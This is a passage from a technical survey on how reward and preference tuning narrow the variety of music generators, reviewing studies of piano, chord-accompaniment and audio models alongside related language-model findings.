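A reward that covers ten seconds does not measure how a song develops, so tuning on it does not improve form. This alone does not reduce the variety of musical forms, because outputs with equal rewards stay as likely relative to each other as they were in the base model.

Preference tuning reduces variety if good form requires passages that score poorly on their own. Suppose a developer scores a three-minute song by averaging the scores of 18 ten-second excerpts. A song that opens with a quiet minute might score 6.0 in six excerpts and 7.5 in the other twelve, for an average of 7.0. A song that is full and loud throughout scores 7.5. At β = 0.1, the difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the loud song by about 150, even though the quiet opening may make the other song's ending effective. This is conjecture too, since it assumes that quiet passages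 score lower.

### A preference for the familiar

Raters may also favour whatever sounds typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it causes much of the lost diversity in language models. They draw on psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that people judge easily processed material to be better and truer. As a measure of how typical an output is, they take its log probability under the base model, and they write the reward as

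r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p₀(x) + noise

where r_true is the output's real merit, α is the strength of the bias, and the noise does not depend on the output. Putting this into the optimum gives

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x)^γ · exp( r_true(x)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the base model's existing biases, much as a lower sampling temperature does. If the four styles of folk song had equal merit and α and β were both 0.1, γ would be 2. The styles' shares would change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of styles would fall from 3.6 to 2.9.

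Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of rated chatbot answers. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response with the higher probability under the base model tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. This is good evidence of a tendency, but it doesn't precisely measure the effect on tuning. The fit uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Part of α may also reflect merit, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

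Collecting more votes would not remove such a bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it, because the raters really have that preference. The mechanism could plausibly apply to music, since people also come to like music they hear repeatedly, but the evidence comes from text. Music typical of a generator's training collection may also be unfamiliar to the people who rate its clips. A direct test would present listeners with pairs of clips that experts consider equally good and check whether they choose the one to which the base model assigns the higher probability.

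### What happened in language models

The loss of variety first became well documented in text. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tuned a language model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared them with summaries from the same model before the reward stage, when it had only learned to imitate good examples. After the reward stage, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. They found no real difference on a third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, or in early experiments on following general instructions.

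Kirk and colleagues found that a larger penalty reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, but they do not explain why. In theory, a larger penalty should keep the tuned model closer to its starting point and so preserve more variety. However, the theory describes the optimum that training is heading toward, and a real training run may stop somewhere else.

Later work has questioned how much of the loss is due to preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues followed the open language model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training on 15 tasks, measuring how much its answers to the same prompt differed in meaning:

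| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in imitation stage | Change in DPO stage | Change in reinforcement stage | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The imitation stage, which trained the Think version on solutions written by just two other models, removed most of its variety before DPO began. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of examples, so it had more variety left for DPO to remove. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised training can leave a model either less or more varied than its training examples, depending on the model and the data. Song generators often go through similar stages. Someone who compares only the first and last versions of such a generator could blame preference tuning for a loss caused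 by a narrow set of fine-tuning recordings.

RL-Zero seems to contradict the theory even more, since it used reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and kept nearly all its diversity. But its versions solved only 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems in one test set, against 93% for Think, so training had not come close to maximizing the reward. The kind of reward also mattered. Versions tuned to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those tuned to write working code kept 88%.

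Image generators provide a closer parallel to audio diffusion. Liu and colleagues found that the embeddings of generated images occupied a steadily smaller region as GRPO training went on. Given the same prompts and starting noise, the tuned models produced repetitive subjects and compositions.

### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

Tuning is meant to narrow the output somewhat. If a base model produces hiss, stray notes and songs that break off halfway, tuning that removes these failures will lower its diversity score, and few users would complain.

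Losing the unaccompanied songs in the example is an improvement if the user expected a band and the model failed to generate one, but a loss if the songs belong to the old tradition of singing ballads without instruments. If they are failures, only the other three styles count, and their effective number is 2.9 in the base model, 2.8 at β = 1 and 1.7 at β = 0.1. In that case, mild tuning mostly removes failures, while strong tuning also removes good music.

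Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety matters among outputs that meet a standard of quality. They gave language models 108 open-ended programming tasks and counted the programs that ran without errors and behaved differently from one another. Preference-tuned models produced more of these than their base models because many more of their programs ran, but the programs that ran were less varied. Both results can hold for music. Out of 20 clips, a base model might produce 8 usable ones, each in a different style, while a tuned model might produce 18 usable ones in 10 styles. A user who picks the best of 20 has more choice with the tuned model, but any two of its usable clips are more likely to sound alike.

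Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of narrowing on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On a task that required following exact format instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57 to 64% on mathematics problems and less than 10% on one set of programming problems, where nearly all the loss came from removing wrong answers. Story writing is closer to music and has no such check. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6, while a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

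A similar test for music would be to generate many clips per prompt from the base and tuned models, discard the failures from both, and compare the variety of equal numbers of the remaining clips. If the tuned model's clips are still less varied, tuning has removed usable music as well as failures; otherwise, it has removed only failures. Deciding what counts as a failure is hard. A standard based on technical faults such as noise, silence or broken endings is fairly safe, but one based on predicted enjoyment would repeat the bias of the reward. For instance, a minimum enjoyment score of 6 on Audiobox Aesthetics would exclude the Cage sonata for prepared piano.

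## Repeated patterns in reward-tuned note and chord generators

Generators that write notes or chords are well suited to studying loss of variety because researchers can read the output directly. If a thousand pieces contain the same notes at the same moments, researchers can see this in the musical scores without relying on an embedding. These models are also small enough to tune several times, changing one part of the setup each time.

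### A piano model tuned too far

Jonason and colleagues tuned SMART, their piano model, on Audiobox's predicted enjoyment with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. After 200 rounds, its music differed from the base model's in the number of notes, the pauses, the pitch range and the loudness. These changes in style do not necessarily mean the music became less varied. Fourteen listeners gave 399 ratings, and the tuned model's clips averaged about 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale. That is a large gain for 50 minutes of training, but the researchers call the study preliminary, and about 28 ratings from one person are weaker evidence than ratings from 28 people.

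The researchers also trained the model for 1,000 rounds, once with the KL penalty and once without it. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but average piano rolls show that the pieces became much more alike. A piano roll is a grid of time against pitch in which a cell is filled while a note sounds. Averaging 1,000 of them gives the share of pieces that have each note at each moment. The average of varied pieces is a blur, but the over-tuned models' averages show distinct patterns because many of their pieces have the same notes at the same moments.

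This evidence is visual, and Jonason and colleagues give no diversity score. A picture can reveal a severe collapse, but not how much variety the model lost or whether the 200-round model had already lost some. It can also miss repetition, because a model that played one tune in twelve different keys would produce a fairly blurred average.

The same grids could be used to measure diversity as the average number of cells in which two pieces differ. If a share q of the pieces fill a cell, two pieces drawn at random differ in that cell with probability 2q(1 − q). Suppose that every piece fills 100 cells. If the set's notes are spread evenly over 2,000 cells, q is 0.05 in each, and two pieces differ in 190 cells on average. If the notes are concentrated evenly in about 105 cells, q is about 0.95 in each, and two pieces differ in only about 10 on average.

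A penalty of β = 0.04 could hardly have prevented the collapse. GRPO measures each reward in standard deviations of its group, and by the formula for the optimal tuned model, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies a clip's odds by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The shorter run stopped at 200 rounds, long before that optimum, which is probably why it could please listeners.

The scores that Jonason and colleagues computed for famous recordings suggest that the reward is higher for consonant music with a steady pulse. A piece by Ludovico Einaudi, a composer known for gentle, repetitive piano music, got 7.41 for enjoyment, close to the Chopin waltz's 7.60 and well above the Nancarrow and Cage pieces. Some of the gap may come from the sound of the instruments. Cage's piano has screws and bolts between its strings, and Nancarrow wrote for a player piano, whereas SMART's clips all use the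 same sampled piano.

The predictor rates the Chopin and Einaudi pieces almost equally, although the two composers wrote quite different music. Many kinds of piano music could presumably earn a high reward, yet the over-tuned model converged on a few patterns. This also suggests that the predictor's ratings don't fully explain the repetition.

### An agent that plays safe chords

The second experiment concerns live accompaniment, in which a musician improvises a melody and a model, usually called an agent in this setting, adds chords in real time. The agent has to choose each chord before it receives the melody note that will sound with it. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, trained a base model by imitation on pop songs. When its first chords did not fit the melody, it continued its own progression regardless of what the musician played, so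 they used reinforcement learning to train it to recover.

Their reward comes from neural networks and contains no human ratings. One part uses a pair of networks that embed melodies and chord sequences, trained to place the melody and chords of one song close together and those of different songs far apart. This part of the reward is the cosine between the two embeddings. The other part comes from a network that looks at melody and chords together and estimates the probability that they belong to the same song. The agents are therefore tuned for fit between melody and chords rather than for preference, but the two agree fairly well. In 192 comparisons by ten musicians, the tuned agents beat the base model, and systems with higher rewards tended to win more often. The clips lasted eight seconds, which is too short for a listener to get tired of repeated chords.

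The tuned agent, ReaLchords, fitted its chords to the melody better but varied their lengths less. The entropy of chord lengths fell from 2.21 to 1.35. The exponential of the entropy, as used in the Vendi score, gives the effective number of chord lengths, which fell from about nine to about four. The agent mostly held its chords for two or four beats, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as a shift to "safer" progressions.

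The rewards explain only part of that fall. Tuning also pulled the agent towards a teacher model that sees the whole melody in advance. For an agent tuned with only the teacher and a few rule-based penalties, the figure still fell to 1.80, or about six effective lengths.

Wu and colleagues expected the agent to repeat itself, so they penalized any chord held for more than eight beats. But when they tried to reproduce an older method, which rewards chords to which an imitation-trained model assigns high probability, the agent repeated a single chord throughout despite the penalties. This is a clear example of typicality bias, because the method rewards typicality directly.

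### Harmony against variety

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (GAPT) measures the loss of variety in the chords. The researchers rebuilt ReaLchords, added versions of the reward networks that receive only rhythm, and tuned additional agents with and without an extra reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's chords from real ones. Each system then accompanied the same melodies. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. The Vendi score is computed over the chord sequences for all the melodies together, so it measures across-prompt diversity, with each melody serving as a prompt.

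| System | Harmony, test melodies | Vendi score, test melodies | Harmony, Wikifonia | Vendi score, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.37 | 29.5 | 0.36 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, rebuilt | 0.48 | 21.0 | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| PPO, no discriminator | 0.48 | 20.8 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| PPO with discriminator (GAPT) | 0.50 | 26.6 | 0.47 | 11.3 |
| GRPO, no discriminator | 0.46 | 16.9 | 0.44 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.48 | 26.6 | 0.46 | 11.6 |
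| Chords written by people | 0.73 | 27.9 | 0.78 | 11.0 |

Without the discriminator, PPO cut the Vendi score by 29% on the test melodies and by about half on melodies from Wikifonia, a collection not used in training. GRPO cut it by 43% on the test melodies and 58% on Wikifonia. This version of GRPO does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the collapse does not depend on that step. The PPO agent received a small bonus for spreading its probability over more chords, but its output was no more varied than that of the rebuilt ReaLchords, which had no such bonus.

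Some of this narrowing was desirable. The base model's chords fitted the melody little more than a third of the time and were more varied than the chords people wrote, so part of their variety was error. On Wikifonia, about two-thirds of the PPO agent's drop in variety only brought it down to the level of human chords. On the test melodies, less than a fifth of the drop did so, and the agent's chords ended up much less varied than human ones.

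The chords also became simpler. On the test melodies, human accompaniments average 3.28 different notes per chord and the base model's average 3.22, but those of the agents tuned with PPO and no discriminator average 3.00 or 3.01. If every chord has three or four notes, these averages imply that the share of four-note chords, such as sevenths, fell from 22% in the base model to 1% or less in the tuned agents. The researchers report the averages to show that no system raised its harmony score by playing dense chords, not to measure simplification.

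The note count agrees with the Vendi scores, and it is a useful check on them because it does not depend on the network that produces their embeddings. That network also supplies part of the reward used to tune the agents, and the scores reflect only the differences it detects.

### How a discriminator restores variety

The discriminator receives a chord sequence without its melody and estimates the probability D that the sequence comes from real music. The agent receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D). The researchers keep training the discriminator during tuning, using real sequences and the agent's latest ones.

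An ideal discriminator would give D = p_real/(p_real + p), where p_real is the probability of the sequence in real music and p its probability under the agent. The extra reward would then be

log( 1 + p_real/p )

Suppose that a chord sequence makes up 2% of real music. If it makes up 20% of the agent's output, it receives a reward of about 0.10. If it makes up only 1%, it receives 1.10. The reward for a sequence therefore falls as the agent uses it more. The reward for fit does not fall with repetition, so a plain chord that goes with most melodies receives the same reward however often the agent uses it.

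In practice, a discriminator can become so good at recognizing what the agent plays that the extra reward stays near zero and the agent learns nothing from it. The researchers therefore updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the agent in the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when the extra reward had averaged more than 1 over the last three steps, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. They updated the discriminator only 67 times in 1,000 steps.

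With the discriminator, the Vendi score on the test melodies returned to 90% of the base model's. Over three training runs, the score averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without, with a standard deviation of 1.5 or less, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in harmony is less certain because it is barely larger than the variation between runs.

The balance between the rewards matters too. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.50 to 0.46 and added no variety. When the researchers dropped all the rule-based penalties, the agent produced sequences that were not valid chords. A discriminator that also received the melody as input restored less variety, with a score of 23.5. The researchers suspect that this discriminator memorized training pairs.

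The discriminator rewards similarity to real music, and variety returns because that music is varied. Most of the training songs were pop. An agent would lose reward for chords that were unusual but fitting, so the method can restore the variety of its reference collection but does not reward going beyond it.

### What musicians noticed

Twelve experienced musicians played with the base model, ReaLchords and GAPT without knowing which was which. They played a set melody, improvised through a change of key, and then improvised freely while watching the upcoming chords. The Vendi scores for these sessions were 12.5 for the base model, 9.8 for ReaLchords and 11.8 for GAPT. The models' scores differed less than in simulation. One musician complained that ReaLchords "keeps giving me the same two chords" and was a little boring. Another said the base model was slow to adapt and its chords did not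 really match, but it sometimes tried novel progressions. A third said GAPT "catches my key and chord changes faster".

The musicians rated GAPT significantly higher than ReaLchords for speed of adaptation and for their own sense of control. The researchers plausibly attribute these ratings to GAPT's greater variety, but the questionnaire had no question about variety. An agent that follows a change of key more quickly will also play a wider range of chords, so faster adaptation could have caused the variety instead.

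Musicians want more than variety from a generator. In *ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), six musicians played with the base model and two tuned agents. They preferred a tuned agent to the base model by a wide margin, and none chose the base model for their final performance. The musicians also tried a temperature of 0, at which the agent always plays its most probable chord. They found the agent more adaptive at this setting, but five of the six went back to a temperature of 1 for the final performance to get more varied chords. Several complained that the agent had little sense of song structure, such as a four-bar pattern or a resolution at the end of eight bars.

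### What caused the narrowing

In SMART, the base model and the over-tuned models have the same training data, so the data cannot explain the difference between them. But the experiment uses only one kind of reward, so it can't show how much of the collapse comes from what that reward scores highly and how much from optimizing it for so long.

In the accompaniment experiments, variety collapsed even though the networks behind the main reward learned from existing songs rather than human ratings, so this kind of narrowing does not require raters with narrow tastes. A fixed score that a model can reliably raise in a few ways seems to be enough. The comparison of PPO agents with and without the discriminator is also the cleanest in this literature, because the agents differ in nothing else.

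Two newer experiments show that the reward also affects which features narrow. In *SymphonyGen*, He, Nan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to tune an orchestral generator towards the average audio embedding of just five pieces of cinematic game music. Over 200 pieces, the mean number of active instrumental tracks fell from 15.4 to 6.0, and its standard deviation from 6.9 to 1.7. Besides the shift in style towards fewer tracks, this shows a loss of range, because the standard deviation fell even as a share of the mean, from 45% to 27%. A measure of rhythmic change in the melodies kept its spread, so the orchestration narrowed much more than the melodic rhythm. Some narrowing was intended, since He and colleagues were aiming for one style. They leave a direct test of diversity, with many pieces built on the same harmonic outline, to future work.

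A reward with no preferred style gives a more mixed result. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) tuned a language model to write tunes that obey rules in the prompt, such as a key, a metre or a number of bars. A program checked each tune, and every tune that obeyed all the rules earned the same reward. On 332 prompts that did not ask for a repeated form, the entropy of the pitches within a tune rose from 2.02 to 2.17 after tuning, but the share of distinct bars among the first eight fell from 53% to 41%. In a sample of Irish tunes, that share was 83%. Copying a bar that already obeys the rules is a safe way to obey them again, much like repeating a chord that fits.

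However, different tunes did not become more alike. In a separate run that began from a model already fine-tuned on Irish tunes, 220 prompts produced 167 distinct tunes before the reward stage and 182 after. Repetition can evidently increase within pieces while decreasing between them. The prompts differed, which helps keep the tunes distinct, and the experiment does not show what happens when a user repeats a request.

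### From short clips to whole songs

SMART's reward covers ten seconds of piano, which is five bars at a moderate tempo. The accompaniment agents were tuned on sequences of up to 64 beats, or 16 bars, with no voice, instruments or production. Neither experiment can show whether tuning makes whole songs follow the same form, such as every folk song building from a lone guitar to a big last chorus.

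Both settings also make a collapse easier than it would be in a song generator. SMART's prompts specify little more than a tempo and a time signature, so nothing in them makes the outputs differ, whereas a text prompt for techno will rarely produce a folk song. The accompaniment agent must choose each chord before it receives the note, so a plain chord that fits many possible notes is a safe choice. A generator that writes melody and chords together doesn't face this uncertainty. In a GAPT experiment that replaced the fixed melodies with a second model that adapts to the chords, the agent without a discriminator scored 5.7 for variety, against 18.1 for the base model, so mutual adaptation may make the problem worse.

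However, songs can become uniform in more ways than chord sequences, because a song generator's reward can also favour a certain vocal tone, mix or drum sound. Any developer who played a few outputs in a row would notice a collapse like that of the 1,000-round piano model. A partial loss like the accompaniment agent's is much easier to miss, because every result still fits the melody and only the rarer chords are gone.

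## Polish and drift in reward-tuned audio generators

Tuning can change more than notes and chords in an audio generator, because the generator also determines the mix, the instruments and the recording quality. One claim is that tuning makes audio generators converge on polished, generic production. If so, tuned clips should score higher on production quality, fit their prompts less closely and resemble one another more. Researchers often measure production quality and fit to the prompt, but rarely measure how much the clips resemble one another.

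### Cleaner sound, further from the reference

*MR-FlowDPO* provides the most detailed evidence on polish. Researchers at Meta took a flow-matching model with 400 million parameters and had it make 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. They scored every clip for fit to the prompt with CLAP, for production quality with Audiobox Aesthetics, and for a property they call semantic consistency. They then ran DPO on 90,000 pairs in which the preferred clip won on all three scores, by a wide margin on at least one. To separate the effects, they also tuned versions with fewer rewards and tested each on 1,000 instrumental tracks from a private, high-quality collection:

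| Rewards used in tuning | Production quality | Enjoyment | CLAP score | Tempo unsteadiness | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Text | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Text and production | 8.33 | 7.47 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| Text, production and semantic | 8.26 | 7.55 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Every tuned version scores higher for polish and is further from the reference tracks. The production reward accounts for most of the rise in FAD. Fit to the prompt also improves in every version, but this is not an independent check because CLAP was one of the rewards.

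Tempo unsteadiness is the standard deviation of tempo estimates from successive 3.33-second windows of a clip. It falls clearly only when the semantic reward is added to the other two, and tuning on the text reward alone increases it. A lower value means that each clip keeps a steadier tempo, but different clips may not have similar tempos, since a set of perfectly steady clips could range from 60 to 180 beats per minute.

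The semantic reward may favour typical music directly. The researchers trained a HuBERT network on music and sorted its internal features into 1,024 clusters. The reward measures how clearly each moment of a clip belongs to its nearest cluster, averaged over the clip. Since a cluster centre is an average over many moments of music, common sounds should score higher than sounds that fall between clusters. Silence and noise also scored highly, so the researchers set an upper limit on this reward when they chose pairs. They report no measure of variety that would show whether the reward narrowed the output.

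Some of the drift probably reflects better sound. FAD against MusicCaps, where many captions describe poor recordings, rose from 2.70 to 6.47 for this model and from 4.96 to 11.26 for a larger one, MelodyFlow. A model that stops producing hiss will move away from a collection that contains a lot of it. But FAD against the high-quality collection also rose, from 1.73 to 2.73 for the larger model, so poor reference recordings don't fully explain the drift.

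This kind of drift can occur without preference tuning. The researchers trained another version by imitation alone, with each clip's reward scores written into its prompt, and then prompted it with very high scores. Its production quality on MusicCaps was 8.25, slightly above the tuned model's 8.10, and its FAD was 8.73, well above the tuned model's 6.47. Aiming for high scores seems to cause drift, whether through tuning or through the prompt.

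The amount of drift varied between runs. With 32,000 human-labelled pairs, FAD reached only 0.82, but production quality rose by only 0.22 points. The same number of automatically labelled pairs gave a FAD of 0.92, and 90,000 gave 1.23, with larger gains in production quality. In most runs, more polish came with more drift. The main exception was a run that dropped the rule that the preferred clip must win on all three scores, where production quality still rose to 7.99 and FAD stayed at 0.76. However, four other runs without the rule, which trained for 20 epochs instead of the usual 10, ended with a FAD between 1.16 and 1.52.

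Results from song generators are also mixed. *JAM* (2025) describes a small song generator tuned with several rounds of DPO. Between the first round and a variant of the third, one of its SongEval ratings rose from 3.88 to 4.41, while FAD worsened from 0.122 to 0.179 and the genre score fell from 0.72 to 0.704. In the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, DPO on music experts' choices raised production quality from 8.27 to 8.39 and similarity to the caption from 0.416 to 0.447. Polish and fit to the prompt can therefore improve together, at least when the gains are small.

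### Polish at the expense of the prompt

The clearest loss of fit to the prompt comes from experiments in which Wang and colleagues tuned ACE-Step, an open diffusion model, on audio-language models' grades for the seven qualities mentioned earlier. Prompt alignment, together with style and instrumentation, made up 40% of the total. Some runs requested all seven grades at once and others requested them one at a time. After 125 updates, the researchers compared the tuned and base models on three outside scores that had played no part in the training:

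| Judge | Grades requested | CLAP score | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Together | −26% | +61% | +14% |
| Qwen2-Audio | One at a time | −34% | +31% | +8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Together | +4% | +1% | +7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | One at a time | +8% | +5% | +5% |
| Music Flamingo | Together | −18% | −11% | −15% |
| Music Flamingo | One at a time | +6% | +3% | +3% |

With Qwen2-Audio as judge, the two scores that don't depend on the prompt rose more than in any other run, and the CLAP score fell by a quarter to a third. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the reward favoured generic polish over adherence to the prompt. Adherence was supposed to count for a large part of the reward, so Qwen2-Audio's grades for it were presumably inaccurate.

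There is good evidence that the clips follow their prompts less closely, but weaker evidence that the music became generic. A lower CLAP score shows that clips match their own prompts less well, but not whether they all moved towards one sound or departed from their prompts in many different ways. Comparing the clips with one another would show which happened. Another test is to check how often a clip matches its own prompt better than the other prompts in the test set, since generic clips would match many prompts about equally well.

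The large rise in SongEval may be a clue, because that score tends to be higher for pop. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, found that pop makes up 47% of the songs on which SongEval was trained, with an average rating of 3.50 against 2.44 for jazz. SongEval reproduced this gap on real recordings, even with equal numbers from each genre. Its scores also rose with a recording's similarity to pop (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 on two collections). Listeners preferred pop to classical music in about 68% of pairs, but SongEval scored pop higher in 81%.

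A shift towards pop could therefore raise SongEval scores and lower CLAP scores for prompts that ask for other genres. That would fit the Qwen2-Audio results, but Wang and colleagues do not report the genres of the tuned model's clips. Zhang and colleagues warn that tuning on SongEval could reduce diversity, though they do not test this on a generator.

Results with the other judges show that the loss depends on the quality of the grades. With Qwen3-Omni, all three outside scores rose. When Music Flamingo graded all seven qualities together, it gave them the same grade on more than 98% of clips. Tuning on these grades lowered every outside score while raising the judge's own grades. Even with separate grades, a longer run had worse outside scores after 150 and 200 updates than after 50 and 100, although its reward kept rising. This is over-optimization, but it did not make the music more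 polished.

A reward also has to detect a requested feature to preserve it. In separate runs, Wang and colleagues used prompts that asked for a particular tempo. Tuning on a beat tracker's measurements raised the tempo score from 0.27 to 0.56, while tuning on Qwen3-Omni's grades achieved about a quarter of that gain. For prompts that asked for a key, tuning on measurements raised accuracy from 4% to 13%, while tuning on the grades did not improve it.

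Nor do all rewards favour the same kind of polish. Wang and colleagues' MusicGen runs, each tuned on a single automatic score, changed the three scores as follows:

| Tuned on | CLAP score | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 |
| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 |
| Audiobox | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 |

Tuning on SongEval lowered the Audiobox score, and tuning on Audiobox lowered the SongEval score. The two scores should have risen together if every reward led to the same polished sound. Two developers who use different rewards may therefore end up with models that sound less alike, even if each model produces less varied output than before.

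### Choosing clips without changing the model

Kim and colleagues used their TuneJury reward in three ways: to choose among finished clips (best-of-N selection), to adjust a model's starting noise, and to select clips for further training. Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so it shows which clips the reward scores highly without the side effects of training. For each of 100 prompts, they generated up to 32 clips and kept the one with the highest reward. This can make a clip at most 32 times as likely as before, because the clip still has to appear among 32 random draws. Tuning with a weak KL penalty has no comparable limit.

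They repeated this with four models and compared the chosen clips with 706 tracks of real music. Each cell gives the figure without selection and then with the best of 32:

| Model | Reward | FAD, CLAP embedding | FAD, MERT embedding | MAD | Average distance between chosen clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, medium | 0.31 → 1.33 | 0.411 → 0.372 | 3.88 → 4.60 | 1.35 → 1.22 | within 10% |
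| MusicGen, large | 0.39 → 1.37 | 0.382 → 0.381 | 3.91 → 4.74 | 0.77 → 0.72 | within 10% |
| AudioLDM2 | −0.82 → 0.43 | 0.755 → 0.673 | 7.56 → 4.99 | 2.28 → 1.25 | 0.151 → 0.209 |
| ACE-Step Turbo | −0.75 → 1.21 | 0.725 → 0.581 | 6.36 → 3.88 | 4.96 → 2.83 | 0.092 → 0.153 |

Both MusicGen models drift away from real music when measured by FAD with the MERT embedding, but move slightly towards it when measured by MAD, which uses the same embedding. FAD with the CLAP embedding improves for one of them and hardly changes for the other. If a paper reported only one of these distances, its conclusion would depend on which one. For the other two models, all three distances improve overall, but not steadily. AudioLDM2's MAD falls to 0.84 with eight candidates, then rises to 1.25 with 32.

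Kim and colleagues tested whether this late rise in MAD came from a loss of variety by averaging the distances between the 100 chosen clips. The average grew by 39% for AudioLDM2 and 66% for ACE-Step. Because the clips had spread out, the researchers attribute the rise to drift. The test measures variety directly, and its result contradicts the idea that a preference reward must favour one generic sound.

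The result applies only to across-prompt diversity, because each set contains one clip per prompt. The two models whose clips spread out also started with low rewards. Perhaps their weak clips shared faults, and selection removed them and left more of what the prompts described. CLAP scores rose too, which supports this explanation, but they can be misleading. *SCORE* (2025), a study of general audio, found that choosing clips by production quality raised the CLAP score by about 3% while another measure of fit to the prompt fell.

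### Adjusting the noise and retraining the model

In the second application, Kim and colleagues adjusted each clip's starting noise five times, each time calculating how to change it to raise the reward. TangoFlux's reward rose from a low −0.98 to 0.58, its MAD fell from 4.26 to 2.05, and its CLAP score improved. Stable Audio Open Small started with a higher reward, which rose from 0.16 to 0.40, but its MAD rose from 1.07 to 1.57 and its CLAP score fell slightly. The same reward may bring a weak model closer to real music by removing faults but move a better model further away. This is a reasonable guess at best, because the test covered only two models and used only 30 prompts for the second.

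The third application is the expert iteration described earlier, in which a small flow-matching model trained on the best 90 of its own 900 clips. The researchers tried three learning rates, which set how much each update changes the model, and repeated the procedure for three rounds at the lowest rate:

| Version | Reward | MAD | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.26 | 1.76 | 0.092 |
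| One round, lowest learning rate | −0.10 | 2.05 | 0.111 |
| One round, middle learning rate | 0.11 | 2.04 | 0.120 |
| One round, highest learning rate | 0.15 | 2.43 | 0.116 |
| Two rounds, lowest learning rate | −0.22 | 2.59 | 0.114 |
| Three rounds, lowest learning rate | −0.43 | 2.74 | 0.111 |

After one round, the reward had risen by 0.17 to 0.42, and so had MAD. Kim and colleagues point out that the TuneJury reward contains nothing to keep the model close to real music, and they attribute the trade-off to the objective rather than to a badly chosen setting. That is plausible, but the smaller increases in MAD are weak evidence for it, because MAD appears to be noisy with 100 clips per set. Without any training, the medium MusicGen model's MAD went from 1.35 without selection to 1.97 with the best of four, then down to 1.22 with the best of 32. An increase of 0.3 is smaller than that swing.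 The rise at the highest learning rate and the continued rise over three rounds are more convincing.

Unusually, the reward itself fell below its starting point over the repeated rounds. Kim and colleagues suggest that each round drew its clips from a narrower model and had no way to broaden it again, but they did not measure variety in these rounds. Each round ran for 5,000 updates of 16 clips, so the model trained on each of the 90 clips nearly 900 times. Faults in those clips could also have built up over the rounds and lowered the reward, whether or not the music became less varied.

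The competition entry by Kim and colleagues avoided this drift. They ranked clips by reward and CLAP score together, kept 64, and mixed five copies of each into about 535,000 clips of real music. The reward and CLAP score rose, and FAD improved from 0.468 to 0.432. A short final stage used only the selected clips, but they made up less than 0.1% of the earlier mixture, so some of the gain may come from the additional training on real music.

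The researchers also conditioned an instrumental generator on TuneJury scores for full songs. It learned to insert sounds resembling vocals, which inflated the reward. Its FAD was worse, at 0.515, compared with 0.337 for a model conditioned on scores for the instrumental parts alone. TuneJury gives higher average scores to clips from prompts with lyrics, probably because the strongest generators made many of those clips.

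### What the TuneJury reward favours

Raising the TuneJury reward also does little to move a model's output towards real music, and the output can drift away from it even as the reward rises. Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to score 100 real recordings and 100 clips from each of four generators. People had rated the real recordings highest for musicality, but TuneJury's scores ranked them third, behind two versions of MusicGen. Only one of TuneJury's four training collections includes real music. In that collection, listeners chose the real track in 59% of the comparisons that included one, while versions of Suno won 67 to 69% of theirs. Many of the real tracks were amateur recordings, which helps explain the listeners' choices.

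The scores also differ between kinds of real music. In MTG-Jamendo, average scores by tag span about two points, with happy, folk and jazz near the top and industrial and experimental near the bottom. In the Free Music Archive, the most-played tenth of tracks averages 0.08 and the least-played tenth −1.41. Some of these differences may reflect quality, since better recordings probably attract more plays. But TuneJury ranks jazz highly and SongEval ranks it low, so at least one of them must measure something other than quality. A model tuned on TuneJury would probably drift toward different music than one tuned on SongEval.

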